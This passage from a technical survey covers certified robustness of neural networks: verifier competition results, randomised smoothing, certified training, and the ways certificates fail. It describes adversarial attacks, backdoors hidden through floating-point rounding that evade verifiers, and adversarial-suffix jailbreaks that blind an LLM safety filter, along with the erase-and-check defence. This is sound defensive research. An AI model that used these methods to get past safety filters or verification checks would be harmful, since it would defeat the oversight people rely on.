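α,β-CROWN won with 2,344.0 points. It combines linear bounds, slopes tuned by gradient ascent, and branch and bound, and runs mostly on graphics processors. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems, or 94%. It had also won the previous year, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. These are its 2026 results on some of the benchmarks:

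| Networks | Problems | Proofs | Counterexamples | Not solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, aircraft collision avoidance, 5 inputs | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet photographs, 138 million parameters | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| TinyImageNet classifier, 3.6 million parameters | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers, 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Road-sign classifiers with two-valued weights | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
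| CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet classifiers trained for certification | 60 | 27 | 11 | 22 |
| Small vision transformers, about 70,000 parameters | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

A network's number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN proved every property of the largest network in the table but failed on more than a third of the problems for the smallest image classifiers. Some of the VGG-16 properties let the attacker change only one pixel. The transformers contain operations that are harder to enclose between straight lines than ReLU is.

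The share of properties a tool solved does not show how it would do on ordinary test images, because the makers of several benchmarks removed easy cases. For the vision transformers, they left out images on which PGD found a counterexample and images that simple linear bounds could certify. They warn that this benchmark may not expose faulty verifiers because so few counterexamples remain. ACT, which finished tenth overall, got full marks for proving all 200 of these properties, 77 more than the winner. No tool produced a counterexample, so the scoring gives little evidence of whether the extra proofs are sound.

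An entry called SuperSimple shows how much branch and bound adds. It runs PGD to look for a counterexample, then tries linear bounds without splitting. It found 1,007 counterexamples, compared with 1,182 for α,β-CROWN, but only 544 proofs, compared with 1,982. Removing easy cases probably exaggerates this difference. Even so, SuperSimple solved 149 of the 150 problems on one benchmark of malware classifiers.

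### A verifier written by an AI agent

The runner-up, Vibecheck, scored 2,278.6 points, within 3% of the winner, and PyRAT came third with 1,813.6. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, mostly using Claude Opus 4.8. Vibecheck combines several established ways of bounding a network with a branch-and-bound solver for graphics processors, which they describe as "maybe new". It had no wrong answers in the main track, while α,β-CROWN had one.

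Vibecheck's team had long experience with verifiers, so its success does not show that someone new to the field could do the same. Bak had already written nnenum, an older verifier that finished eleventh in 2026, although it ran without a graphics processor and attempted about half as many benchmarks.

Once someone has written down the property, a verifier can run without an expert to work out why the defence might fail or design a loss function for it, as experts did for adaptive attacks. The competition required scripts that installed and ran each tool automatically. Settings still affect how many proofs a tool finishes in time, and the organisers want to reduce tuning in future competitions. NeuralSAT's developers say their tool needs no tuning. If the software is correct, a bad setting can prevent a tool from finding a certificate but can't make it issue a false one.

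### Certifying a majority vote

Randomised smoothing avoids the size limit because it doesn't use the network's internal structure. Its standard form comes from *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019). At the time, no other certified defence had been shown to work on full-size ImageNet photographs.

Start with any classifier f, called the base classifier. The smoothed classifier g adds random noise to the image and returns the class that f is most likely to choose:

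g(x) = the class c with the highest P(f(x + η) = c)

Here η is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every pixel value. Let p_A be the probability of the most likely class, A, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that g still answers A after any change with an L2 norm below

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) ≈ 2.33.

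The proof uses the worst base classifier f consistent with these probabilities. The noisy copies of x form a cloud around it, and if the attacker moves the image by δ, the whole cloud moves by δ. The worst f gives wrong answers at the points that become much more likely after the move, which are the points farthest in the direction of δ. It therefore answers A on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ and something else on the other side.

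Only distance along that one direction now matters. The boundary must be σΦ⁻¹(p_A) away from x, because that leaves a share p_A of the cloud on the near side. Moving the image by δ brings it closer to the boundary by ‖δ‖, so the probability of A is still at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ)

By the same argument, the runner-up's probability can rise to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ). Class A stays ahead as long as the lower bound on its probability is larger than this upper bound, and solving for ‖δ‖ gives R as the certified radius. Cohen and colleagues also proved that no larger radius can be certified from p_A and p_B alone.

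Suppose σ = 0.5, p_A is at least 0.99, and all the remaining probability goes to one rival, so p_B = 1 − p_A. Then

R = 0.25 × (2.326 + 2.326) ≈ 1.16

If the attacker moves the image by 1.0, class A still gets at least Φ(2.326 − 2) ≈ 63% of the votes. At a distance of 1.16, the guaranteed share falls to 50%, so A may no longer win.

The argument requires no assumptions about f, so smoothing works for any network. But f has to classify very noisy images well. Cohen and colleagues trained f on images with the same kind of noise. Newer systems pass the noisy image through a diffusion model, a network that can remove noise, and then use an ordinary classifier.

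### Estimating the vote by sampling

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it:

1. Classify a small number of noisy copies, usually 100, and take the most common answer as the guess for A.
2. Classify a much larger number of new noisy copies, such as 100,000, and count the votes for A.
3. From this count, compute a lower confidence bound on p_A that has a probability of at most α, usually 0.001, of being too high.
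4. If the bound is above 0.5, set p_B = 1 − p_A and return A with the radius σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Otherwise, abstain.

The second step needs new samples because the class that won the first vote may have won by chance. With α = 0.001, about 99,100 votes out of 100,000 are enough to establish p_A ≥ 0.99, which gives the radius of 1.16 in the example.

Each image's certificate therefore has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong. Over the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, the expected number of wrong certificates is at most 10, so they would raise the certified accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points on average.

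Sampling also limits the radius. Suppose f answers A for every possible image, so that the true radius is infinite. After n unanimous votes, the best lower bound is p_A ≥ α^(1/n). For n = 100,000 and α = 0.001 this is 0.99993, and the certified radius is about 3.8σ. More votes help very little:

| Unanimous votes | Largest radius certified with 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ |
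| 1,000,000 | 4.35σ |

More noise raises this ceiling but makes the images harder to classify. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) measured this trade-off on CIFAR-10 for a system with a diffusion model, using 10,000 votes per image. The table gives certified accuracy at different L2 radii.

| Noise σ | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
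| 0.25 | 86.6% | 57.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 73.5% | 49.5% | 28.6% | 11.2% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 48.0% | 32.2% | 19.3% | 10.3% | 4.9% |

The zeros come from the ceiling. With σ = 0.25 and 10,000 votes, no certificate can reach beyond 0.8, however robust the classifier is.

Sun and colleagues used a second smoothed classifier to choose the noise level σ for each image, instead of using one level for every image. This classifier also certifies that it would make the same choice for nearby images. The final radius is the smaller of the two certified radii, and the two failure probabilities are added together. The system certified 45.3% at radius 0.5 and 6.7% at radius 2.0. It beat all three fixed noise levels at radius 2.0, but did worse than σ = 0.25 or 0.5 at radius 0.5. They also formalised their proofs in the proof checker Lean.

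Certification is slow. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds per ImageNet image, so they certified only 500 ImageNet photographs. Sun and colleagues report 14 seconds per CIFAR-10 image for standard smoothing, using a newer processor but a much larger model and a tenth as many votes. Ordinary prediction with the smoothed classifier needs fewer votes. With 100 votes, a prediction took 0.15 seconds per ImageNet image, but the classifier abstained on 12% of images because the result was too close. With 10,000 votes, it abstained on 1%.

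Like a verifier, the procedure needs no expert once someone has chosen the noise level, the number of votes and the acceptable failure probability. The evaluator has to fix these before seeing the result, because rerunning the test until it gives a larger radius would invalidate the stated confidence.

### Training networks for certification

Verifiers rarely certify much of an ordinary network's accuracy at useful budgets, because the ranges they compute widen with each layer. *Certified training* makes the bounds part of the training objective. For each training image, the program computes lower bounds on the margins and changes the weights to raise them. In *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, the budget starts at zero and grows to 8/255 over the first half of training, so the network can learn the task before the bounds become hard to satisfy.

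Training a network to have tight bounds usually lowers its clean accuracy. The training penalises loose bounds even if the network is robust, and making the network simpler is one way to tighten them. Cohen and colleagues quote the developers of an early method, who said that many of their networks' weights "become identically zero".

Newer methods use the bounds less strictly. MTL-IBP, for example, combines the loss from interval bounds with the loss from an ordinary attack. Another approach, distillation, trains the network to imitate a teacher. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) uses teachers that resist attacks but need not have certificates, and reports gains comparable to the best recent improvements. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) presents a similar method.

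For the 2026 competition, Konstantin Kaulen trained six networks with MTL-IBP and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. A complete verifier gives a definite answer whenever it finishes, so true robust accuracy lies between the certified accuracy and the certified accuracy plus the share of timeouts. The last column gives this range, ignoring numerical errors.

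| Dataset and L∞ budget | Network | Clean | Certified | Timed out | True robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% | 66.0–72.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% | 60.3–74.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% | 35.5–36.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% | 34.6–35.9% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% | 27.8–30.2% |
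| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% | 28.4–32.4% |

At 2/255, the wide CIFAR-10 network has the lower certified accuracy of the two but may be the more robust, because the verifier timed out on 1,433 of its images. Across all six networks there were 2,994 timeouts, which would take about 35 days to run one after another. At 8/255 there were few timeouts, so a faster verifier would certify few additional images. These networks misclassify, or can be made to misclassify, more than 63% of the images.

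A different approach limits how quickly the network's output can change. If moving an image by a distance d can change its margin m by at most Kd, then no change to the image smaller than m/K can alter the answer. K is called a Lipschitz constant. Cullen and colleagues write that such certificates can be ten times faster to compute than those from smoothing, but are often smaller and suit fewer kinds of network. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* describes these methods as clearly the best for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, so the 35.5% in the table is not the highest certified accuracy at that budget.

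### Certified accuracy beside accuracy under attack

Certified accuracy can be compared with accuracy under attack only at the same norm and budget. Smoothing gives L2 certificates, while the best-known leaderboards use L∞. An L2 certificate can cover an L∞ budget if its radius is large enough. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by ε gives an L2 distance of ε√3072, or about 55ε. An L∞ budget of 2/255 therefore needs an L2 radius of about 0.43, and 8/255 needs about 1.74. The smoothing figures below are the best that Sun and colleagues report at radii 0.5 and 1.75.

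| CIFAR-10, L∞ budget | Certified by a verifier | Certified by smoothing | Top RobustBench entry, under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 66.0% | 57.0% | Not tested at this budget |
| 8/255 | 35.5% | 8.8% | 73.7% |

At 8/255, the RobustBench network's accuracy under attack, 73.7%, is more than twice the accuracy verified for the certified network. Part of the difference comes from clean accuracy (93.7% for the RobustBench network and 57.2% for the certified one), and part from the two kinds of training, which produce networks with different strengths. The certified network's true robust accuracy is at most 36.8%, so the verifier is not the main reason for its low score. The RobustBench network's true robust accuracy could be close to 73.7% or much lower, because an attack gives only an upper bound.

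The smoothing figures look poor here partly because they were converted from L2 to L∞. Smoothing protects against every change within the L2 radius, including large changes to a few pixels, which an L∞ budget rules out. On ImageNet, certified accuracy at a given L2 radius has risen considerably since 2019. The newer figures come from Sun and colleagues' comparison of current methods, and each row shows the best method.

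| L2 radius on ImageNet | Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | Best in the 2025 comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 64.4% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 52.4% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 25.2% |

These radii are still small. With pixel values from 0 to 255, a radius of 1.0 lets an attacker change one value by 255, a hundred values by about 25 each, or a thousand by about 8 each. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) likewise describes smoothing as certifying only against small attacks and reducing accuracy on ordinary images.

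These ImageNet results have no counterpart on RobustBench's L∞ table, where the budget is 4/255. A full-size ImageNet input has 150,528 values, so a certificate would need an L2 radius of about 6.1 to cover that budget. With σ = 1.0, the highest noise level in the 2025 comparison, 10,000 unanimous votes certify a radius of only 3.2. Research on verifier-based training usually uses ImageNet images shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, with an L∞ budget of 1/255.

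## Judging what a certificate is worth

A valid certificate can still be of little use. It may cover only tiny changes, or leave out the kind of change an attacker would make, and the answer it certifies may be wrong. The verifier may also have a bug, or its proof may apply to a slightly different network from the one in use. *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) argues that today's certificates may be more "security theater" than security.

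### When the budget or the norm does not match

An L2 certificate needs a radius of about 1.74 to cover every L∞ change of up to 8/255 to a 32×32 colour image. Smoothing certificates usually have much smaller radii. In *Breaking certified defenses*, Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) measured the average certified radius on ordinary CIFAR-10 images at four noise levels. The last column below converts each radius into the largest L∞ change it is guaranteed to cover.

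| Noise σ | Average certified L2 radius | L∞ change covered |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.6/255 |
| 0.25 | 0.30 | 1.4/255 |
| 0.50 | 0.47 | 2.2/255 |
| 1.00 | 0.78 | 3.6/255 |

Newer systems do better, but even they certify few images at a radius of 1.74.

Cullen and colleagues give a general rule for converting between norms. If a certificate covers all Lp changes up to r, and the input has d values, then it is sure to cover Lq changes only up to

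min(d^(1/q − 1/p), 1) · r

Converting an L2 certificate to L∞ divides the radius by √d, as in the table. Converting from L∞ to L2 leaves the radius unchanged, but the resulting guarantee is also weak. An L∞ certificate for 8/255 guarantees an L2 radius of only 8/255, because an L2 attacker may put the whole change into one pixel value, and changing one value by 9/255 already exceeds the L∞ limit. An attacker needs only one adversarial example, so a certificate in the wrong norm may offer little protection.

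A certificate can also cover the right kind of change but far too little of it. In MetaRoom, a benchmark in the 2026 verifier competition, networks recognise indoor objects from a robot's camera. The property to verify is that the answer stays the same when the camera moves, which would matter to a robot's designer. But according to Ladner and colleagues, the movements are tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre or a four-thousandth of a degree. A proof for such a movement gives almost no assurance about a robot that drives across a room.

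Even a large radius is hard to interpret without knowing the data. Cullen and colleagues point out that a radius of 2 around one image might include all the other images in a dataset or none of them.

### Changes outside the property

Some changes that hardly affect what people see are very large in every usual norm. In a 32×32 colour picture that is black on the left and white on the right, shifting the edge by one pixel changes 96 values from 0 to 1, an L2 distance of about 9.8. Adding a 5×5 white patch to the black side changes 75 values, an L2 distance of about 8.7. Both changes are far beyond any radius in the table and more than 30 times an L∞ budget of 8/255. Cullen and colleagues also warn that the usual certificates are unlikely to cover rotations and shifts.

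Researchers can specify other properties to verify, but each one leaves something out. The competition's benchmark of sentence classifiers tries to cover rewordings. Its makers took a sentence, changed characters and words, and had a language model paraphrase it. They turned each version into a list of 30 numbers and drew the smallest box that contained them all. The verifier must prove that the classifier gives the same answer everywhere in the box. A paraphrase that nobody generated may fall outside the box, and some points inside may correspond to no sentence. A proof therefore covers the whole box, but the verifier cannot check the choices that determine how well the box represents "the same meaning".

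### Certified wrong answers

Researchers measure certified accuracy on labelled test images, but a model in use receives images without labels. A certificate then guarantees only that the model gives all nearby images the same answer, even if that answer is wrong.

Cullen and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that ignores its input and assigns every image the same class with probability 0.75. If the noise level is σ = 0.5 and one other class gets the remaining probability, the smoothing formula gives every image a certified radius of about 0.34. On CIFAR-10, this classifier would certify every image but classify only 10% correctly, because the dataset has ten classes of equal size.

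Attacked images can carry certificates too. If an attacker moves an image well past the boundary of its true class, all its new neighbours may share the wrong answer, and the wrong answer is then certifiably stable. Ghiasi and colleagues built an attack that looks for such images. Instead of limiting the norm of the change δ, it maximises

L(x + δ) − λ₁C(δ) − λ₂TV(δ) − λ₃D(δ)

Here L rises as the classifier becomes more confident in a wrong class. C measures the overall shift in colour, TV measures how rough the change is, and D measures how much the change differs between red, green and blue. The λs set the weight of each penalty. The penalties favour smooth changes that lighten or darken parts of the picture, which people hardly notice even when the norm is large. To attack a smoothed classifier, the researchers averaged L over 400 noisy copies of the image, so that the wrong class would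 win the vote by a wide margin.

In one example, a smoothed ImageNet classifier misclassified a black swan as a hook, with a large certified radius. The next table compares average certified radii.

| Dataset | Noise σ | Ordinary images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
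| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

On CIFAR-10, a user who trusted images with large certified radii would have favoured the attacked ones. On ImageNet, the attacked images had smaller radii at the two higher noise levels, though the attack tried only ten of the 999 wrong classes to save computation. The attack also worked on networks trained with interval bounds. Nine small CIFAR-10 networks with an L∞ budget of 8/255 gave, on average, correct, certified answers for 28% of ordinary images and wrong, certified answers for 33% of attacked images.

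Ghiasi and colleagues acknowledge that none of these certificates was false. The attacker had moved each image farther than the certificate covers. If the attacker cannot exceed the certified radius, the certificate is still useful on an image of unknown origin. Suppose the model receives an image with a certified radius of 0.5, and nobody could have altered it by more than 0.5. The original image is then inside the certified region, so the model would have given it the same answer. That answer may still be wrong, but the attacker did not cause the error. Cullen and colleagues accept this reasoning but object that real attackers need not respect the limit, and that without it the certificate does not help a user distinguish clean images from attacked ones.

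### Using certificates to find attacks

Cullen and colleagues also claim that certificates can help an attacker. The evidence comes from an earlier paper by some of the same researchers. Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Et Tu Certifications*, built an attack on certified models that uses the certificates to choose its steps:

1. Compute the certified radius at the current image. No image within that radius can change the answer, so there is no point in trying one.
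2. Step just beyond the radius, in the direction that most reduces the leading class's advantage over the runner-up. Repeat until the answer changes.
3. Compute the certified radius of the wrong answer. Every image within it is also wrong, so move back towards the original by slightly less than this radius. Repeat to make the change smaller.

If the wrong answer has a certified radius of 0.2, for instance, the attacker can reduce the change by almost 0.2 and the input will still be misclassified. The results below are for smoothed classifiers with σ = 0.5. The sizes are medians over the successful attacks.

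| Dataset | Attack | Success rate | Median L2 size | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Using certificates | 90% | 2.02 | 0.34 s |
| MNIST | PGD | 91% | 2.17 | 2.04 s |
| CIFAR-10 | Using certificates | 91% | 0.83 | 0.53 s |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 92% | 0.92 | 2.17 s |
| ImageNet | Using certificates | 63% | 1.14 | 4.49 s |
| ImageNet | PGD | 82% | 2.05 | 51.46 s |

On MNIST and CIFAR-10, certificates made the attack several times faster and its changes to the images 7–10% smaller, at nearly the same success rate. The larger difference on ImageNet is harder to interpret because PGD succeeded on more of the images there, and those on which only PGD succeeded may have needed larger changes.

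The researchers advise developers to release only the predicted class, because anyone who knows the class probabilities and the noise level can work out the certificate. This precaution matters against black-box attackers, but evaluators normally assume a white-box attacker, who can compute the certificates anyway. The finding is therefore much more a reason to be careful about what a deployed system reveals than a reason to doubt a certified accuracy.

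Evaluators can also use the same attack to bound how much a certificate could improve. A certificate gives a lower bound on the distance to the nearest misclassified input, and a successful attack gives an upper bound. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, the attack typically found an adversarial example 56% farther away than the certified radius, so a better certificate could increase the radius on a typical image by at most 56%.

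### Proofs about real numbers and code that rounds

Most proofs treat a network as a function of real numbers, but computers run it in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds after every operation. In single precision, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 because 2²⁴ + 1 is rounded to 2²⁴, while in double precision it gives 1. The order of operations also matters, since 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1 in either format.

Attackers can exploit rounding errors. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, attacked the complete verifier built by Tjeng and colleagues. They dimmed a test image until the verifier could only just prove it robust. They then found the allowed change that came closest to altering the network's answer, and added random changes of at most 0.0000002 per pixel until rounding errors altered it. They tried this on 64 images, each with five ways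 of computing the network in PyTorch, a standard library. The attack worked in 82 of the 320 cases. The fastest method of computing convolutions, which also has the largest rounding errors, accounted for 32 of the successes.

Jia and Rinard warn that verifying a slightly larger budget than the one claimed, say 0.1 for a claim of 0.09999, does not guarantee the claim, because some networks may magnify rounding errors by far more than the margin. A sounder remedy for rounding error is to restrict weights and internal values to multiples of fixed steps. All exact results are then evenly spaced, and if the rounding error is less than half the spacing, rounding to the nearest allowed value removes it.

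These attacks used images placed at the edge of what the verifier could prove. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, asked whether ordinary images are also at risk. Murray tested a formally verified certifier that uses Lipschitz constants and computes in exact arithmetic. On three normally trained networks, Murray found false certificates only for budgets from about 0.00000004 to 0.000002. At the usual budgets, an attack found no counterexample to any certificate for an ordinary test image.

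The result changed when the attacker could choose the weights. Murray added 1,000,000 to every value in the last hidden layer of a digit classifier and subtracted its effect in the next layer. In exact arithmetic the two steps almost cancel out. But near a million, single precision can store values only to the nearest sixteenth, which leaves rounding errors after the subtraction. Clean accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%. The certifier approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images at an L2 budget of 0.3, and at least 24 of these certificates were false. Similar changes produced at least 204 false certificates on a dataset of clothing images and 370 on CIFAR-10.

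In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) hid backdoors in a digit classifier by planting a small sum that switches the network's behaviour and whose result depends on the precision or the order of addition. One version had 98.11% accuracy in double precision and 0.11% in single precision. Another, running on a graphics processor, failed when it classified one image at a time and worked when it classified ten together. All ten verifier set-ups they tested missed at least two of the backdoors, though one of those two never activated in any of the eight environments they tried.

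Randomised smoothing has the same problem. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) constructs a case where smoothing certifies a radius of 1.26 even though an adversarial example exists at distance 0.8.

A certificate's value depends partly on who made the network. False certificates from rounding seem to be rare when a developer trained the network in good faith and the certificates have some margin, but an ordinary certificate may be worthless if the network comes from someone who wants it to pass.

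Sound certification methods often lose little speed or certified accuracy. Voráček and Hein's version of smoothing runs at essentially the same speed as standard smoothing and gave very similar certificates on the image classifiers they tested. Murray's certifier subtracts a bound on the rounding error from the margin before issuing a certificate. In single precision, this lowered certified accuracy from 95.40% to 95.31% for the digit classifier, but from 35.95% to 27.52% for the CIFAR-10 classifier. In double precision, certified accuracy did not fall. The method assumes standard rounding rules, which some hardware does not follow.

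Networks also change form before deployment. *TorchLean* (2026) describes how a network's meaning can drift at each conversion, from PyTorch to an exported file and then to a verifier. It proposes defining the network once, in the proof language Lean, and using that definition both to run and to verify it. *Lazy Arithmetic using Systolic Arrays for Closing the Verification Gap* (2026) notes that most verification is done on computers and servers, so the guarantees may not survive the move to a small embedded chip. Checking the final program directly would avoid this problem, but *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports that general software verifiers do not scale well to large networks.

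### Bugs in verifiers

A verifier is a large program and can be wrong. In the 2023 competition, a tool called Marabou reported proofs for every problem in a benchmark of vision transformers. No other tool found a counterexample, but the proofs later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver.

Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, therefore made a test with known answers. They trained networks to be wrong at a planted point near an input and robust to PGD everywhere else, so any verifier that certifies the network as robust around that input has a bug. Zimmermann and colleagues planted similar points to test attacks, but here the attacks were meant to miss them. Zhou, Shen and colleagues kept only the points that neither AutoAttack nor PGD with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps could find, which left 206 counterexamples in 26 small networks.

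The well-known verifiers α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou all failed. On networks with average pooling, a layer that averages small blocks of values, α,β-CROWN falsely proved 10 of 20 properties in its standard mode. NeuralSAT made the same mistakes. Both used a library that calculated bounds as if the blocks never overlapped, so the bounds were wrong when they did. The library's developers have since fixed this error. On most other kinds of network, no tool gave a false proof.

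Two verifiers that share a library can agree because both contain the same error, so a second verifier is a better check if it has little code in common with the first.

The competition now includes tests of this sort. Kaulen and colleagues added one from SoundnessBench in 2025, and another benchmark consists of logic puzzles with known answers, converted into networks. In the 2026 main track, eight of the thirteen tools had at least one result that the organisers counted as incorrect or as lacking a valid counterexample. Most of the 1,135 such results came from Agate, an early version of a new tool, but NeuralSAT had 94 and nnenum 58.

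### Why the 2026 competition changed its checks

Rounding also makes it hard to decide whether a counterexample is valid. Earlier competitions allowed a small tolerance on the limits in the property. Suppose the budget is 0.03 and the tolerance is 0.0001, and a network gives the right answer for every change up to 0.03 but fails at 0.03005. One tool could correctly prove the property while another returned the change of 0.03005 as a counterexample. Both answers would count as correct, even though they contradict each other, because the tolerance extends the limit to 0.0301.

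For 2026 the organisers removed the tolerance on inputs. They use a fixed version of a standard program to run the network on each proposed counterexample, and treat the result as follows.

| Proposed input | Output when rerun | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Within the stated limits | Violates the property | Full points, and any tool that proved the property is wrong |
| Within the stated limits | Falls short of a violation by at most 0.0001 | Full points, but no effect on other tools' proofs |
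| Outside the stated limits | Any | Not a valid counterexample |

The middle row protects tools whose arithmetic differs slightly from the organisers'. Ladner and colleagues accept that this is a compromise. The standard program also rounds, so a counterexample very close to the boundary might be valid under one version and not another. Fixing the version makes the outcome repeatable, but the definition of a valid counterexample still depends on the software.

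The rule does not check proofs, so accepting one still means trusting the verifier. The organisers eventually want to require verifiers to output proofs that a separate, simpler program can check, which some verifiers can already do. This would protect against bugs in the verifier's search, but a proof that assumes real-number arithmetic might still not hold for the network when it runs in floating point.

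### The case for certification

When a certified defence has a sound proof that covers the program that actually runs, no attack can find a counterexample to the proven property, even with a better optimiser, a more patient expert or a stronger AI agent. Robust accuracy measured by attacks lacks this guarantee and has often fallen once someone tried a better attack, as it did for k-Winners-Take-All and *The Odds are Odd*. The guarantee becomes more valuable as AI agents get better at finding attacks.

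Defenders of certification have answers to most of the objections. The constant classifier certifies every image, but its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 would be 10%, so nobody reading a published comparison would mistake it for a good model. A certified wrong answer is a failure of accuracy, which a robustness certificate isn't meant to prevent. Murray has answered the floating-point objection in practice, as have Voráček and Hein, by building methods that account for rounding, at least for some kinds of network. Norms and budgets can be too narrow, but this is also true of attack-based tests, which usually use the same ones and prove less about robustness within them.

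Cullen and colleagues address the opposing view that partial protection is still an improvement, and that researchers who write for specialists are not responsible for what others read into their work. They agree with the first point, but reply that the word "guarantee" will lead users to neglect other defences, and that people without technical training will eventually rely on these systems. This is a prediction about how people behave, and they call for research on it. It is a good argument for describing certificates more carefully, but certificates remain just as informative to someone who reads them correctly.

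Certificates also expose weak claims, including claims by the developers who report them. A developer who reports certified accuracy has to name a norm and a budget, and cannot blame a poor figure on a lack of good attacks. The certified CIFAR-10 networks from the 2026 competition did poorly at 8/255, but their true robust accuracy is known to within about 1.3 points. You can also use certified images to test an attack. If an attack seems to change the network's prediction on a certified image within the budget, either the attack made a change that isn't allowed or the certificate is false, and checking the altered image shows which.

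The strongest case is where the property is close to what people need. The competition's Cersyve benchmark has nine control tasks, each with a state described by two to six numbers, such as positions and speeds. For each task, one network marks some states as safe. The verifier has to prove two things for every state in a bounded region:

- every marked state obeys the safety limits;
- from any marked state, the controller's next action leads to another marked state.

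Together these imply that a system which starts in a marked state never breaks its safety limits. This guarantee mainly assumes that the equations for how the system moves are accurate. It doesn't require a norm, a sample image, a label or a guess about what an attacker might do.

The same verifiers can attempt proofs for both these control tasks and the camera movements of a hundredth of a millimetre, but they cannot determine which proof matters more. An evaluator who runs attacks uses judgement mostly to decide which attack to try next and when to give up, whereas one who relies on certificates has to choose the property to prove and then check what the result covers.

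A person still has to check what has been proved, even when AI does much of the other work. Murray developed the ideas, the computer-checked proofs and the software with Claude Code and ChatGPT. The proof checker could confirm that each step followed, but Murray still went through the definitions, assumptions and final theorems by hand to make sure they had the intended meaning.

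## Guarantees for systems built on language models

The certificates used for image classifiers do not carry over to large language models. Verifiers already struggle with vision transformers of about 70,000 parameters, and language models have billions. A user can also type anything, so there is no small set of allowed changes to check. Researchers have instead looked for guarantees about simpler parts of the system, such as a filter that screens the model's inputs or a program that controls its actions.

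### Certifying a filter for harmful prompts

Some jailbreaks add a string of tokens to a harmful request so that a safety filter no longer recognises it. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, introduced a defence against these called erase-and-check. If the attacker adds the string at the end, it works as follows:

1. Run the filter on the whole prompt.
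2. Remove the last token and run the filter on the rest. Repeat this until d tokens are gone.
3. Reject the prompt if the filter flags any of these versions as harmful.

Suppose the filter flags a request P, and an attacker adds a suffix α of at most d tokens. One of the shortened versions is then P itself, so the procedure must reject the prompt:

if filter(P) = harmful, then erase-and-check(P + α) = harmful for every α with |α| ≤ d

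The proof doesn't depend on how the filter works or how the attacker chose α. The certified accuracy on harmful prompts is therefore at least the filter's ordinary accuracy on them, which the evaluator can measure without running an attack. Kumar and colleagues tried two filters. Llama 2, a general language model that they asked to judge each prompt, recognised 92% of 520 harmful prompts. DistilBERT, a much smaller model that they trained for the task, recognised all 120 in its test set. Without the erasing step, a GCG attack reduced DistilBERT's detection rate to zero by adding only 12 tokens.

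The number of versions the filter has to check depends on where the attacker may add tokens. The table shows this number for a 50-token prompt in which up to 20 of the tokens may be the attacker's.

| Where the attacker may add tokens | Versions to check |
|---|---|
| At the end | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | 811 |
| Scattered anywhere | About 10¹⁴ |

For a prompt of n tokens, the number of versions grows roughly as d, nd and nᵈ in the three cases. With DistilBERT as the filter, covering one block of up to 30 tokens took 0.30 seconds per prompt. Covering scattered tokens took 0.32 seconds for two tokens, 4.59 seconds for four and 28.11 seconds for six.

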